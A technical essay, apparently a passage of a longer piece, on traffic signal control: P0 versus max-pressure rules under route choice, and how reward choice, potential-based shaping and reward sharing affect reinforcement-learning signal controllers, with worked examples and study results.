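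P0 maximises capacity but doesn't minimise delay. In the same model, a planner who knew the demand could give the wide road slightly more green than it needed. The wide road's queue would vanish, the delay on the narrow road would fall to 60 seconds, and everyone's trip would be a minute shorter than under P0.

Some delay on the narrow road is still necessary, because without it nobody would take the longer route. Smith compares this with a network Dietrich Braess devised in 1968, in which a new link makes every trip take longer. Six units of traffic first divide between two routes, each with a travel time of 83. The new link creates a third route that attracts drivers, and once they have adjusted, every route has a travel time of 92. Raising the fixed part of the new link's travel time from 10 to 23 makes the third route unattractive and brings the travel time for every trip back to 83.

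Tolls can deter drivers without making them wait. In the 2022 paper, Smith and colleagues propose replacing the delays in P0 with prices. In the two-road example, drivers would pay the equivalent of 120 seconds of delay on the narrow road and 60 on the wide one. They would choose the same routes as before, but without queues. The full system would need automatic payment and a data connection between the signals and vehicles or passengers.

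### Why the drivers and the signals settle down

Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, extend the argument to networks of any layout. Their proof treats red time as if it were traffic. A road that is red for a share r of the time loses s × r of its capacity, so the total load on the road is

load = flow + saturation flow × share of red

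They assume that the delay depends only on this load and grows without limit as the load approaches the saturation flow. For each road, they take the area under the delay curve from zero to the current load. V is the sum of these areas plus a similar term for driving time.

One more unit of flow on a road increases V by the travel time on that road. One more unit of red increases V by the saturation flow times the delay, the product that P0 compares. A driver who moves to a quicker route therefore lowers V, and so does a signal that moves red time away from the approach with the higher product. If the delay curve is steep enough, V becomes infinite when any road reaches capacity. Small adjustments that never increase V therefore cannot push a road past capacity, provided demand is constant and the network starts within capacity.

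So even though drivers and signals each respond only to their own measurements, they all reduce the same quantity. Smith and colleagues note that no similar result is possible for Webster's rule of equal saturation. But they say the assumption about delay is a major one and may not hold. For example, it fits only part of Webster's own delay formula.

### Max-pressure control with route choice

The same paper tests max-pressure control on a network with one signal and four parallel roads. A main road has a saturation flow of two vehicles a second and its own phase. Three longer bypasses, with one vehicle a second each, share the other phase. The main road must get at least 3/7 of the green, perhaps because the town wants to keep traffic off the bypasses. The most the signal can serve is

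2 × 3/7 + 3 × 4/7 = 18/7, or about 2.57 vehicles a second

Smith and colleagues modify the rule so that green time moves gradually towards the phase with more pressure instead of switching all at once. This makes a steady state easier to reach. Because the road beyond the signal is clear, the pressure of a phase is the sum of its queues, each multiplied by its saturation flow.

Suppose demand is more than two vehicles a second, so that some drivers have to use a bypass. At a route equilibrium, the delay d on the main road must be longer than on any bypass. A queue equals saturation flow × share of green × delay, which gives these pressures:

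main road = 2 × 2 × green × d, which is at least 12/7 × d

bypasses = less than 3 × green × d, which is at most 12/7 × d

The main road always has the higher pressure, so the signal keeps giving it more green. Once the road has all the green, it can serve only two vehicles a second, and its queue grows. The rule therefore has no route equilibrium when demand is between 2 and 2.57 vehicles a second, and it wastes up to 22% of the network's capacity.

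P0 has an equilibrium at these demands. Suppose 2.4 vehicles a second make the trip. Without signal delays, the main road takes 300 seconds to drive and the three bypasses take 310, 320 and 330. P0 gives the main road 60% of the green. The delays are then 60 seconds on the main road and 50, 40 and 30 on the bypasses, so every trip takes 360 seconds. The pressures under P0 are equal, at 2 × 60 = 120 for the main road and 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 for the bypasses. With the same queues, the pressures under max-pressure control would be 144 for the main road and 48 for the bypasses, so max-pressure control would take green away from the bypasses.

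Route choice violates the stability theorem's assumption of fixed turning ratios. If 1.1 vehicles a second always took the main road and 1.3 were spread evenly over the bypasses, the two phases would need 55% and 43% of the time, and the demand would be feasible in the theorem's sense. A long queue on the main road would then be a good reason to give it more green. When drivers can switch, extra green draws more of them to the main road, so the queue there may not shrink. Two roads with the same delay and saturation flow can also have different queues because one gets more green. P0 avoids this by using delay instead of queue length.

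The example depends on the main road's minimum share of green time. If that share were smaller, the main road could have the lower pressure, and the proof would no longer work. The loss also varies between control rules. Smith and colleagues show that Le and colleagues' cyclic version of max-pressure control has no equilibrium in the same network for demands between 2.5 and 2.57 vehicles a second, a range equal to less than 3% of the network's capacity.

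Route choice also raises doubts about subtracting the queue ahead. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Smith and Mounce of a network with two signals and four routes, in which including downstream pressure increased delay at one signal without reducing it at the other. Al Asif and colleagues caution that this result comes from one network under restrictive assumptions, and that ignoring the roads ahead could cause spillback in heavy traffic.

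Another remedy is to control routes too, as the original rule for radio networks did. Al Asif and colleagues report that Gregoire and others adapted this idea in 2016 by directing some vehicles to the roads ahead with the shortest queues. Gregoire's group proved maximum stability, assuming that the share of vehicles the controller can direct at each intersection doesn't depend on its routing decisions.

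### Where P0 falls short

In the two-road example, P0 keeps 120 vehicles waiting at every demand between one and two vehicles a second, but the model assumes that vehicles queueing at the stop line take up no space. *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail* (Smith, Viti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where queues do take up road space and P0 doesn't maximise capacity, even if the roads have room for very long queues. The 2018 slides also include a network where P0 has no feasible equilibrium and queues grow without limit. The version with prices does have a feasible equilibrium on that network, because a price cannot block the road upstream. P0 does maximise capacity in some other models with spillback, so the failure depends on the network.

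*Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (Smith, Iryo and colleagues, 2019) describes two networks in which throughput under either P0 or max-pressure control falls as demand rises further above capacity. The paper's solution is to stop adjusting the signals once demand exceeds a chosen level and keep the green times that the rule produces at that level. This maximises throughput in both networks, but someone has to choose the level.

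In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025) calculated the equilibria between drivers' route choices and signal timings on a two-road network under P0, from light traffic to nearly full capacity. At some moderate levels of demand, they found several stable equilibria with different total travel times. Which one traffic reaches can depend on whether demand has been rising or falling, so the same number of drivers could have longer trips after the rush hour than before it, or shorter ones. They found multiple stable equilibria with several different delay formulas.

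Two of these formulas assign a delay even to an empty road, because a driver who arrives at a random time may meet a red light. With a 60-second cycle and 10% green, Webster's formula puts this delay at about 22 seconds. P0 multiplies the delay by the road's saturation flow, so a wide road can get green time even when it is empty. This helps if drivers will soon need the wide road, but in light traffic it may delay drivers for no benefit.

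### Learned signals and drivers who re-route

Evidence on reinforcement-learning signals with drivers who re-route seems scarce. In Zhang, Yang and Zha's two-signal experiment, for example, vehicles could only go straight, so this feedback could not occur. An agent that learns to shorten queues on fixed routes has much the same goal as Smith's delay-minimising signal. If engineers kept retraining it on the latest traffic, they could repeat the cycle that filled the narrow road. Training with drivers who re-route would help only if the reward covered a long enough period for them to respond. An agent that looks only minutes ahead would give almost no weight to the routes drivers choose the next day.

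In *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. They simulated 60 days of traffic in downtown Denver and controlled 28 of its 39 signalised intersections. Drivers could change route every 60 seconds, and the number of people who chose to drive depended on their delays on earlier days. Each day, the method tried 50 small random changes to the timings in a separate simulation, estimated which changes would help, and adjusted the timings in the main simulation slightly in that direction.

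They also tested the timings from day 50 of each method on the same initial demand:

| Method | Average wait per trip | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Default timings | 249 s | 3,769 |
| Webster's method, updated daily | 230 s | 3,812 |
| Gradual adjustment | 219 s | 3,823 |

Webster's method did better than the default timings, though these mostly just split the green equally. It did not cause the collapse that Smith's example might suggest, but every phase had at least five seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, so no road could lose all its green time. Gradual adjustment reduced waiting by a further 5% but hardly changed throughput. Over the 60 days, searching for the best timings every 15 days did worse than searching once at the start.

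Jiang and colleagues distinguish stable timings from optimal ones. Timings are stable if no small change would improve them for the traffic they produce, and optimal if no alternative would do better after traffic had responded to it. In Smith's network, giving all the green to the narrow road is stable for a signal that takes the traffic as given, because everyone is already on that road, but it wastes half the capacity. The Denver method avoids part of this problem because drivers in its test simulations can change route. It still ignores how each timing change affects the number of people who drive, so it aims only for stable timings. The experiment didn't include P0 or max-pressure control, so it doesn't show whether the daily simulations achieve more than a local rule with a better measure.

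## Choosing and shaping the reward of a learned signal

Webster's method and P0 are equally local, but Webster's method can halve a network's capacity while P0 preserves it, because they compare different quantities. For a learned signal, the equivalent of choosing which quantities to compare is choosing the reward. A bad reward can make traffic much worse even at an isolated intersection.

### Rewards that fail at one intersection

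Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained a signal with four different rewards at a simulated crossroads with two phases. The signal chose a phase every five seconds and learned by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. All other settings stayed the same. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds:

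| Reward at each decision | Average queue | Vehicles served | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus waiting time | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 s |
| Minus queue length | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 s |
| Fall in waiting time since the last decision | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 s |
| Average speed | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 s |

The reward based on waiting time itself led to queues almost six times as long as the reward based on the reduction in waiting time. It also produced the shortest average travel time, probably because the average covers only vehicles that got through, not those still queued at the end.

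Mundane and colleagues suggest that penalties for delay and queues can encourage short-sighted choices and unstable switching. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the good results from the queue reward. A difference in goals is also an unlikely cause. Let w₀ be the waiting time at the start and w₁, w₂ and so on the waiting time after each decision. An agent rewarded for falls in waiting time has this return:

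(w₀ − w₁) + γ(w₁ − w₂) + γ²(w₂ − w₃) + … = w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

An agent with the waiting-time reward is trained to minimise the last bracket, and w₀ is fixed before the agent acts. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, as long as both measure waiting time in the same way and the traffic never stops.

More likely, the waiting-time reward is much harder to learn from. Suppose the total time that waiting vehicles have stood still stays at about 500 seconds. With γ at 0.99, as in the study, the return under the waiting-time reward is about −50,000. A choice that saves 50 seconds at the next decision changes this return by only 0.1%, a difference that a small neural network can easily fail to learn. With the reward for falls in waiting time, the steady total cancels out and the effect of the choice is easier to detect. The three runs with the waiting-time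 reward also served almost the same number of vehicles, so the signal may have settled into the same bad pattern each time, such as favouring one road.

A reward for average speed doesn't account for how long each vehicle has waited. If 19 vehicles pass at full speed while one waits on a side street, the average falls by only 5%, however long that driver has been there. This may be why the average wait was 16.7 seconds with this reward and 4.4 seconds with the reward for reducing waiting time, although the first figure varied widely between runs. Another version multiplies each vehicle's speed by its mass to reduce emissions, so one bus counts as much as 60 motorcycles at the same speed.

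Rewarding an agent only for the number of vehicles that get through can lead to longer delays than a fixed plan, despite the earlier result that links exits to total travel time. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) simulated an intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road where the agent chose how long each green light lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds. When the reward combined the number of vehicles served with penalties for queues and waiting, the average delay was 27.8 seconds per vehicle. The delay rose to 30.7 seconds without the waiting penalty, 32.7 without the queue penalty, and 76.6 without either. Under a fixed plan, it was 49.1 seconds.

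Alsaqabi concludes that an agent rewarded only for vehicles served has no useful basis for dividing up the green time. The reward may also have pushed the agent toward long greens, because it receives one reward per green, however long the green lasts, and discounts future rewards by the number of decisions instead of by time. Over the day, about 25 vehicles a minute use the intersection. With three seconds of yellow, the agent gets credit for about 7.5 vehicles after a 15-second green and about 26 after a 60-second green. The longest greens therefore earn 3.5 times as much per decision, although the same number of vehicles pass each hour. With four phases in a fixed order, they also lengthen the cycle to more than four minutes, which makes drivers wait longer.

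### Pressure as a reward

None of these rewards includes the roads ahead. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, addressed this by turning pressure into a reward:

pressure of a movement = share of the incoming lane's capacity in use − share of the outgoing lane's capacity in use

reward = −(sum of the absolute pressures of all movements)

A year later, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Toward A Thousand Lights*, used a simpler version for a method called MPLight:

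reward = −|total queue on incoming lanes − total queue on outgoing lanes|

An agent rewarded for keeping pressure low could in principle do better than max-pressure control, because it can plan ahead. But its reward uses pressure differently from the max-pressure rule. The rule's stability guarantee comes from how each choice changes the sum of the squared queues, whereas the reward measures the pressure that remains afterwards, which can be low even when queues are long.

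The table below compares three rewards for a single movement between two lanes of equal capacity, with pressure measured in vehicles. The last column uses CoordLight's reward, which adds the two queues together.

| Vehicles waiting | Vehicles queueing ahead | Queue reward | Pressure reward | CoordLight's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 6 | 10 | −6 | −4 | −16 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
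| 30 | 30 | −30 | 0 | −60 |

With 30 vehicles in each lane, the pressure reward is zero, the same as on empty roads. In the second row, the agent can improve its reward by keeping the light red until four more vehicles have arrived.

A closer translation of the rule would reward the agent with the pressure of the phase it serves, weighted by saturation flow. An agent that considered only its next reward would then learn max-pressure control, so the stability theorem would apply but training would not improve on the rule. An agent that also valued later rewards could collect more reward by letting queues grow before serving them.

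The PressLight paper includes a theorem that the learned policy keeps queues bounded whenever demand is feasible. For the proof, Wei and colleagues cite the known stability result for max-pressure control, define the learned policy as the one with the highest long-run reward, and state that stability still holds when each count is divided by the lane's capacity. They don't show that this policy makes the sum of the squared queues fall when queues are long. This step needs its own proof because the reward can be zero on crowded roads. They also assume that training finds the best policy, which deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee.

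In simulations of main roads with three to 16 intersections, however, PressLight had a shorter average travel time than max-pressure control in all ten traffic patterns. With heavy, steady traffic at six intersections, for example, PressLight averaged 160 seconds and max-pressure control averaged 262. Another test kept the agent's observations the same and changed only the reward, from a weighted mix of measures to pressure. This shortened the average travel time from 200 to 160 seconds in steady traffic and from 196 to 185 seconds in traffic with a peak.

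On a one-way road, PressLight's agents also learned to start their green lights about 30 seconds apart, which was the driving time between intersections. This created a green wave without explicit coordination between the agents.

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,510 signals in Manhattan. When they replaced PressLight's pressure reward with queue length, average travel time rose from 600 to 654 seconds. It was 498 seconds under max-pressure control and 473 under MPLight. But only 2,143 vehicles finished their trips under max-pressure control, compared with 3,447 under PressLight and 6,932 under MPLight, so, as at the single crossroads, average travel time may not reflect the drivers who were stuck.

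Pressure can also help as an observation. According to *Expression might be enough* (2021), the best learned method at the time was Efficient-CoLight, whose agents observed pressure but used queue length as their reward. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 reward by Sun and others that weights pressure by the number of passengers, so a full bus counts for more than a car.

### Learned pressure against the plain rule

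Later comparisons were less favourable to the learned versions. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *VLALight*, developed a signal controller that works from roadside video and compared it with older methods on seven traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Three of the datasets gave these average travel times, in seconds:

| Dataset | Fixed timing | Max-pressure | PressLight | MPLight |
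|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 459 | 271 | 286 | 331 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 544 | 306 | 350 | 317 |
| New York 1 | 1,464 | 1,215 | 1,512 | 1,230 |

Max-pressure control was 1% to 24% faster than both PressLight and MPLight on all seven datasets. On both New York datasets, PressLight was also slower than fixed timing.

Poor tuning could explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues trained all the older learned methods with the same learning rate, memory size and network width, although the best settings may differ between methods. In the PressLight paper, Wei and colleagues tuned each method and reported its best result. Researchers also usually know their own method best, which may have helped PressLight in the original study and hurt it in later ones.

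Tuning probably doesn't explain everything. With the same shared settings, CoLight, a method whose agents exchange information with their neighbours, was 15% faster than max-pressure control on New York 1. In the CoordLight experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a different simulator and trained a separate policy for each of seven datasets from the same three cities, and max-pressure control still beat MPLight on five of them. MPLight was clearly better on one Hangzhou dataset, at 282 seconds against 349, but its 1% lead on a New York dataset was smaller than the variation between its own results.

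The time between decisions may also matter. Max-pressure control ignores the time lost in changing phase, while an agent can learn to change less often. The VLALight experiments used 25-second greens followed by five seconds of yellow, so even a signal that changed phase every time lost only a sixth of its time. Chen and colleagues used a decision interval of ten seconds and lost five seconds with each change, which puts max-pressure control at a greater disadvantage. But the CoordLight experiments used a five-second interval with two seconds of yellow, and max-pressure control still usually beat MPLight.

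MPLight's limited observations are another possible cause. Its agents observe the current phase and the pressure of each movement, but a pressure of three could mean three vehicles waiting and none ahead, or 30 waiting and 27 ahead. Advanced-MPLight, a later version, also observes vehicles approaching the intersection. In the CoordLight experiments, it beat plain max-pressure control on all five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets but was slower on New York 1.

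Much of that gain is available without learning. Advanced-MP, a hand-written rule that also considers approaching vehicles, came close to Advanced-MPLight on the same five datasets. The learned version was 1% to 7% faster on four and 2% slower on the fifth. On these smaller networks, learning from pressure seems to improve on a good rule by a few percent, and bad training can easily lose more than that.

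A hybrid can keep part of the max-pressure rule. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which pressure determines the order of the phases and an agent learns how long each should last. The max-pressure theorem doesn't automatically cover this method either, but the agent can make fewer kinds of mistakes because it controls only the durations.

### Adding the queues on outgoing lanes

CoordLight's reward uses the same two queues as MPLight's but adds them:

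reward = −(total queue on incoming lanes + total queue on outgoing lanes)

An agent therefore can't improve its reward by making the two queues equally long.

In the earlier example, CoordLight's reward leads signal A to release eight vehicles out of the network instead of ten towards signal B. PressLight's reward gives the same result if the lanes have equal capacity. With MPLight's reward, A releases the eight only if more than four vehicles are already queueing at B. If B's queue is empty, sending the ten there leaves eight vehicles on A's incoming lanes and ten on its outgoing lanes, a difference of two, while releasing the eight leaves a difference of ten.

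In CoordLight, the sum of all the agents' rewards counts each queue between two signals twice, once for the signal at each end of the link, but counts a queue at the edge of the network only once. Moving a vehicle from an edge queue into one between two signals leaves the first signal's reward unchanged but lowers the second signal's. The total therefore favours holding vehicles outside the network, somewhat as perimeter control does, even when there is plenty of room inside.

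The reward also leaves out part of the harm to neighbours. Suppose A releases a large group of vehicles, and B gives them a green light as soon as they arrive. The link between A and B stays clear, so A gets full credit, even though drivers on B's side streets wait longer, a delay that A's reward doesn't count.

CoordLight had the shortest average travel time on six of the seven datasets and practically tied for the shortest on the seventh. On Jinan 1, it averaged 199 seconds, compared with 274 for max-pressure control and 301 for MPLight. CoordLight also uses richer observations and a new learning algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its reward.

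### Potential-based shaping

PressLight and CoordLight change what the agent is trying to achieve. Sometimes engineers only want to make an existing goal easier to learn. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely. They start with any function Φ of the state, called a potential, which scores how promising the current traffic looks. When traffic moves from state s to state s′, the agent gets this extra reward:

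F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is minus the queue length and γ is 0.99. If the queue falls from 20 vehicles to 15, the extra reward is 0.99 × (−15) + 20 = 5.15. If it then grows back to 20, the extra reward is 0.99 × (−20) + 15 = −4.8.

Over a whole run, the extra rewards almost entirely cancel out:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the best policies stay the same. This result requires the potential to be bounded, or at least to grow more slowly than the discount shrinks it.

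Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any extra reward without this form makes the agent choose a policy that was not optimal before in some decision problem. For example, if an engineer adds a point for each vehicle by which the queue shrinks, with no penalty when it grows, the signal could collect points by repeatedly letting the queue build up and clearing it. Potential-based shaping subtracts those points as the queue grows.

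The reward for falls in waiting time is closely related to this kind of shaping. If w is the waiting time before a decision and w′ the waiting time after it, then

w − w′ = (1 − γ) × (−w′) + [γ × (−w′) − (−w)]

The first term is the waiting-time reward multiplied by a constant. The second is a shaping reward whose potential is minus the waiting time. Mundane and colleagues therefore compared a reward with a scaled and shaped copy of itself. The average queue was 79.8 vehicles with one and 13.6 with the other, so the form of a reward can greatly affect learning even when the best policies are the same. Their episodes lasted only 1,000 seconds, or 200 decisions, so the equivalence is not exact if the agent treats the end of an episode as the end of all traffic. Setting the potential to zero in the final state avoids this.

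Engineers could also use ideas from max-pressure control to design the potential. If the potential were minus the sum of the squared queue lengths around an intersection, the agent would be rewarded immediately for moving vehicles from long queues to short ones. The policies that are best under the original reward would still be best.

### Why shaping cannot repair misaligned rewards

In a system with several agents, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent decision problem. Shaping adds the same amount to the return of all the agent's policies, so its best responses stay the same. Since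 an equilibrium consists of best responses, the equilibria also stay the same.

This limits what shaping can do for signal A. Suppose sending the ten vehicles towards B gives A the highest return from its local reward, and engineers try to discourage this with a potential equal to the negative of B's queue length. With γ at 0.99, A loses 9.9 points when the ten vehicles join B's queue. It then gains 0.1 points at each decision while they wait, and ten points when they leave. After discounting, these gains equal the loss, whether B clears its queue in one minute or 20. A well-trained agent would therefore still send the ten vehicles.

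Under CoordLight's reward, by contrast, A loses ten points at every decision while the vehicles queue at B, and it never gets those points back. This changes A's best response, so the reward can remove a bad equilibrium.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two signals can time their lights for eastbound or westbound traffic, and each does badly if they choose different directions. Both matching choices are equilibria, but the eastbound one is better for both signals because more vehicles travel that way. A potential that is higher when the lights suit eastbound traffic could lead the agents to try that timing earlier and settle on it. A poorly chosen potential could also steer them to the worse equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that shaping can change the joint policy agents learn, because it affects which actions they explore.

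## Sharing rewards and assigning credit among neighbouring signals

Potential-based shaping does not change signal A's incentives, and CoordLight's reward corrects them only for queues on the next link. A more general remedy is to give each agent some of the other agents' rewards. In the earlier example, A earns 10 by releasing ten vehicles towards the congested signal B and 8 by releasing eight out of the network. If A's reward also included B's loss of 10, A would release the eight instead. But B's reward also changes for reasons unrelated to A, and the more signals share their rewards, the harder it is to determine how each signal's own actions affected the reward it received.

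### Adding neighbours' rewards with a fixed weight

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, started from agents that all learn from the network's total reward but observe only their own intersection and the adjacent ones. Each agent has a critic, a neural network that predicts its return. The critic has to predict a total that depends mostly on traffic it has no data about. Their method, MA2C, therefore gives distant signals less weight, using a spatial discount α between 0 and 1:

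reward for signal i = Σ α^d(i,j) × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the local reward of signal j, and d(i,j) is the number of links between signals i and j. Each agent receives only its own reward when α is 0 and the network total when α is 1.

In the example, releasing ten vehicles now gives A a reward of 10 − 10α, so A releases the eight if α is above 0.2. The discount has to be milder if the harm is further away. If B can pass the ten vehicles straight on to a congested third signal, the loss has a weight of α², and A releases the eight only if α is above about 0.45.

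Even a fairly steep discount leaves a lot of noise in the shared reward, because there are more signals at greater distances. On a large grid, a signal has four others one link away, eight at two links and twelve at three. With α at 0.5, the weights of all the other signals add up to eight, so the agent's own reward has only a ninth of the total weight.

MA2C did better than independent learners on a simulated grid and on a network modelled on Monaco. It also tells each agent its neighbours' latest action probabilities, so these results don't isolate the effect of the discount. A cleaner test comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem*. They changed only the reward and trained two kinds of learner. One was a standard form of deep Q-learning. The other was a more forgiving version that gives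 less weight to old experience and, early in training, to outcomes worse than expected, since these may be another agent's fault. The table shows average travel times in seconds:

| Reward (minus queue length) | Jinan, standard | Jinan, forgiving | Synthetic grid, standard | Synthetic grid, forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of own and adjacent intersections | 332 | 255 | 361 | 250 |
| All intersections, weighted by distance | 349 | 275 | 442 | 259 |
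| Plain average of all intersections | 639 | 368 | 749 | 291 |

The plain average did worst every time, even though it lets no signal gain at the network's expense. It must be hard to learn from, and on the synthetic grid the forgiving learner cut the reward's disadvantage from 388 seconds to about 40. These networks had only 12 and 16 signals. None of the agents learned from its own queue alone, so the test doesn't show whether sharing rewards is better than not sharing them.

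Wang, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler formula, in which all neighbours have the same weight:

reward for signal k = rₖ + α × Σ neighbours' rewards

Wang and colleagues warn that an agent becomes greedy when α is 0 and has trouble with credit assignment when α is 1. In their experiments, α is one divided by the number of neighbours, so each agent gets its own reward plus its neighbours' average. The more neighbours an agent has, the less its reward falls when it harms one of them. If A has four neighbours, releasing the ten vehicles gives it a reward of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so it releases the eight instead. If A has ten neighbours, releasing the ten gives it 9, so it goes back to congesting B. In one of their two simulators, they counted every other signal as a neighbour, which gives harm to any one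 neighbour the least possible weight.

In a simulated network of 49 signals modelled on part of Xi'an, the average trip delay was 178 seconds with Co-DQL and 253 seconds with MA2C. The better of two independent Q-learning methods performed about the same as MA2C. But Co-DQL also gives agents their neighbours' average observations and actions, which may explain much of its lead.

Fixed weights are easy to use because they require only the rewards that each intersection already measures, and the agents use those rewards only during training. The main difficulty is choosing the weight, since the best value depends on how congested the neighbours are and how far the harm spreads.

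MA2C is no longer a strong competitor. In a 25-signal test in *SocialLight* (Goel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), trips averaged 598 seconds under MA2C and 395 under another actor-critic method, whose agents used only their own rewards. MA2C's spatial discount has remained in use. *A Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Passage of Emergency Vehicles* (2021) adopted it for a system that routes emergency vehicles and controls the signals along the way, and *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) also uses it.

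### Learning how much to share

A fixed weight can't suit both quiet and busy periods. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) let the agents learn the weights. At each decision, agent j splits its reward between itself and its neighbours, giving agent i a share wⱼᵢ. The shares that each agent gives out, including the one it keeps, add up to one. The reward that agent i learns from is then

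reward for agent i = Σ wⱼᵢ × rⱼ

Sharing therefore moves reward between agents without changing the total. Suppose A keeps 80% of its reward and B passes half of its own to A. A then earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 for releasing the ten vehicles and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for releasing the eight. A avoids releasing the ten mostly because B passes on half of its losses, so B's choice of shares matters as much as A's.

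Each agent has two policies. One chooses the shares and is trained to increase the sum of all the agents' rewards. The other chooses the phase and is trained to increase the agent's own reward after sharing. Training alternates between them. The agents are not guaranteed to find the best shares, because the calculation ignores some of the ways the two policies affect each other and the agents work from local observations instead of the full traffic state.

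Yi and colleagues first tested learned reward sharing on two agents in a corridor with a goal in the middle and one at each end. The middle goal is closer, but only one agent can win it. Agents that learned only from their own rewards both raced to the middle and averaged about 0.5 points each. With sharing, one agent began by giving its whole reward to the other. Neither then had a reason to race, so both went to the end goals and earned almost a full point each. Potential-based shaping couldn't have changed their incentives in this way.

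They then simulated an hour of traffic on a six-by-six grid of signals, with two ten-minute busy periods. On average, vehicles waited for 0.58 red lights per intersection with learned shares, 0.80 with fixed shares and 0.78 with no sharing, so fixed sharing was no better than none. On a network of 33 intersections in Shenzhen, the figures were 1.71, 1.94 and 2.02.

Most agents also kept a smaller share of their reward during both busy periods, and the share fell further in the busier one, when two vehicles a second entered the network instead of one. This fits the ten-vehicle example, where A's greedy choice does harm only if B can't clear its queue. Agents at the edge of the grid kept very different shares from those inside it.

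The method needs more communication than fixed weights do, because the phase policy takes the incoming shares as an input and neighbours must keep sending them after training ends. It also has more to learn, and the right shares keep changing as the phase policies change. It is unclear how the method compares with current ones, because Zhang and colleagues did not include it when they compared VLALight, their video-based controller, with earlier methods in 2026.

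### Difference rewards

Weighted sharing still mixes an agent's own effects with everyone else's. A difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed in 2001, tries to separate them. It is the network objective G minus the value G would have had if this agent had taken a default action and all the others had acted as they did:

Dᵢ = G(action of i, others) − G(default, others)

Suppose signal i is choosing between actions a and a′ while the others' actions stay fixed. Its difference reward then changes by

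[G(a, others) − G(default, others)] − [G(a′, others) − G(default, others)] = G(a, others) − G(a′, others)

The default terms cancel. An action that raises the difference reward therefore raises the network objective by exactly the same amount.

Giving every agent the whole of G also has this property. The advantage of the difference reward is that it removes most of the noise. Suppose A has ten vehicles waiting to go towards B and eight waiting to leave the network, while 20 vehicles wait at B. Depending on its phase, B clears either 4 or 14 of them out of the network. Let G be minus the total queue, and let A's default be a red light for everyone:

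| A releases | B clears | G | G with A on red | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten towards B | 4 | −34 | −34 | 0 |
| Eight out of the network | 4 | −26 | −34 | 8 |
| Ten towards B | 14 | −24 | −24 | 0 |
| Eight out of the network | 14 | −16 | −24 | 8 |

If A learns from G, it sometimes gets −24 for its bad choice and −26 for its good one, only because B acted differently. A needs many trials to average out B's effect, and many more if there are hundreds of other signals. The difference reward is 0 for the bad choice and 8 for the good one, whatever B does.

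The drawback is that someone has to work out what would have happened under the default action, which nobody can observe on a real street. In a simulator, this takes one extra run per signal for every decision, so a network of 196 signals needs 196 extra runs each time. If the simulator predicts the alternative badly, the agent gets the wrong credit.

The proof also covers only a single decision. Over a longer period, an agent's earlier actions affect the traffic used in later comparisons, so the default terms no longer cancel. For example, if the default is a fixed plan, a signal gets more credit for clearing a queue that the plan would have neglected, which gives it some reason to let such a queue form. One way to avoid this is to credit each decision with its effect on the whole future return instead of adding up the credits over time.

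*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) compares local, global and difference rewards in problems where agents choose between resources that can become crowded. In one problem, 100 agents choose among six sections of a beach. A section with x people adds x × e^(−x/6) to the total reward, and it adds the most when x is six. The highest possible total is 11.04, reached when five sections have six people each and the other 70 people are in the sixth.

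An agent in the crowded section has a local reward of almost zero. If it moved to a section with six people, its local reward would be 7 × e^(−7/6) = 2.18, so an agent maximising its local reward would move. But its arrival would lower the new section's value from 2.21 to 2.18. The difference reward for moving is about −0.03, so under that reward the agent does better to stay. In the experiment, difference rewards produced higher totals than local or global rewards.

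The best solution leaves 70 agents in a section worth almost nothing. A difference reward serves whatever objective G the designer chooses, so if G is the total queue, the reward can also lead signals to neglect a quiet side street.

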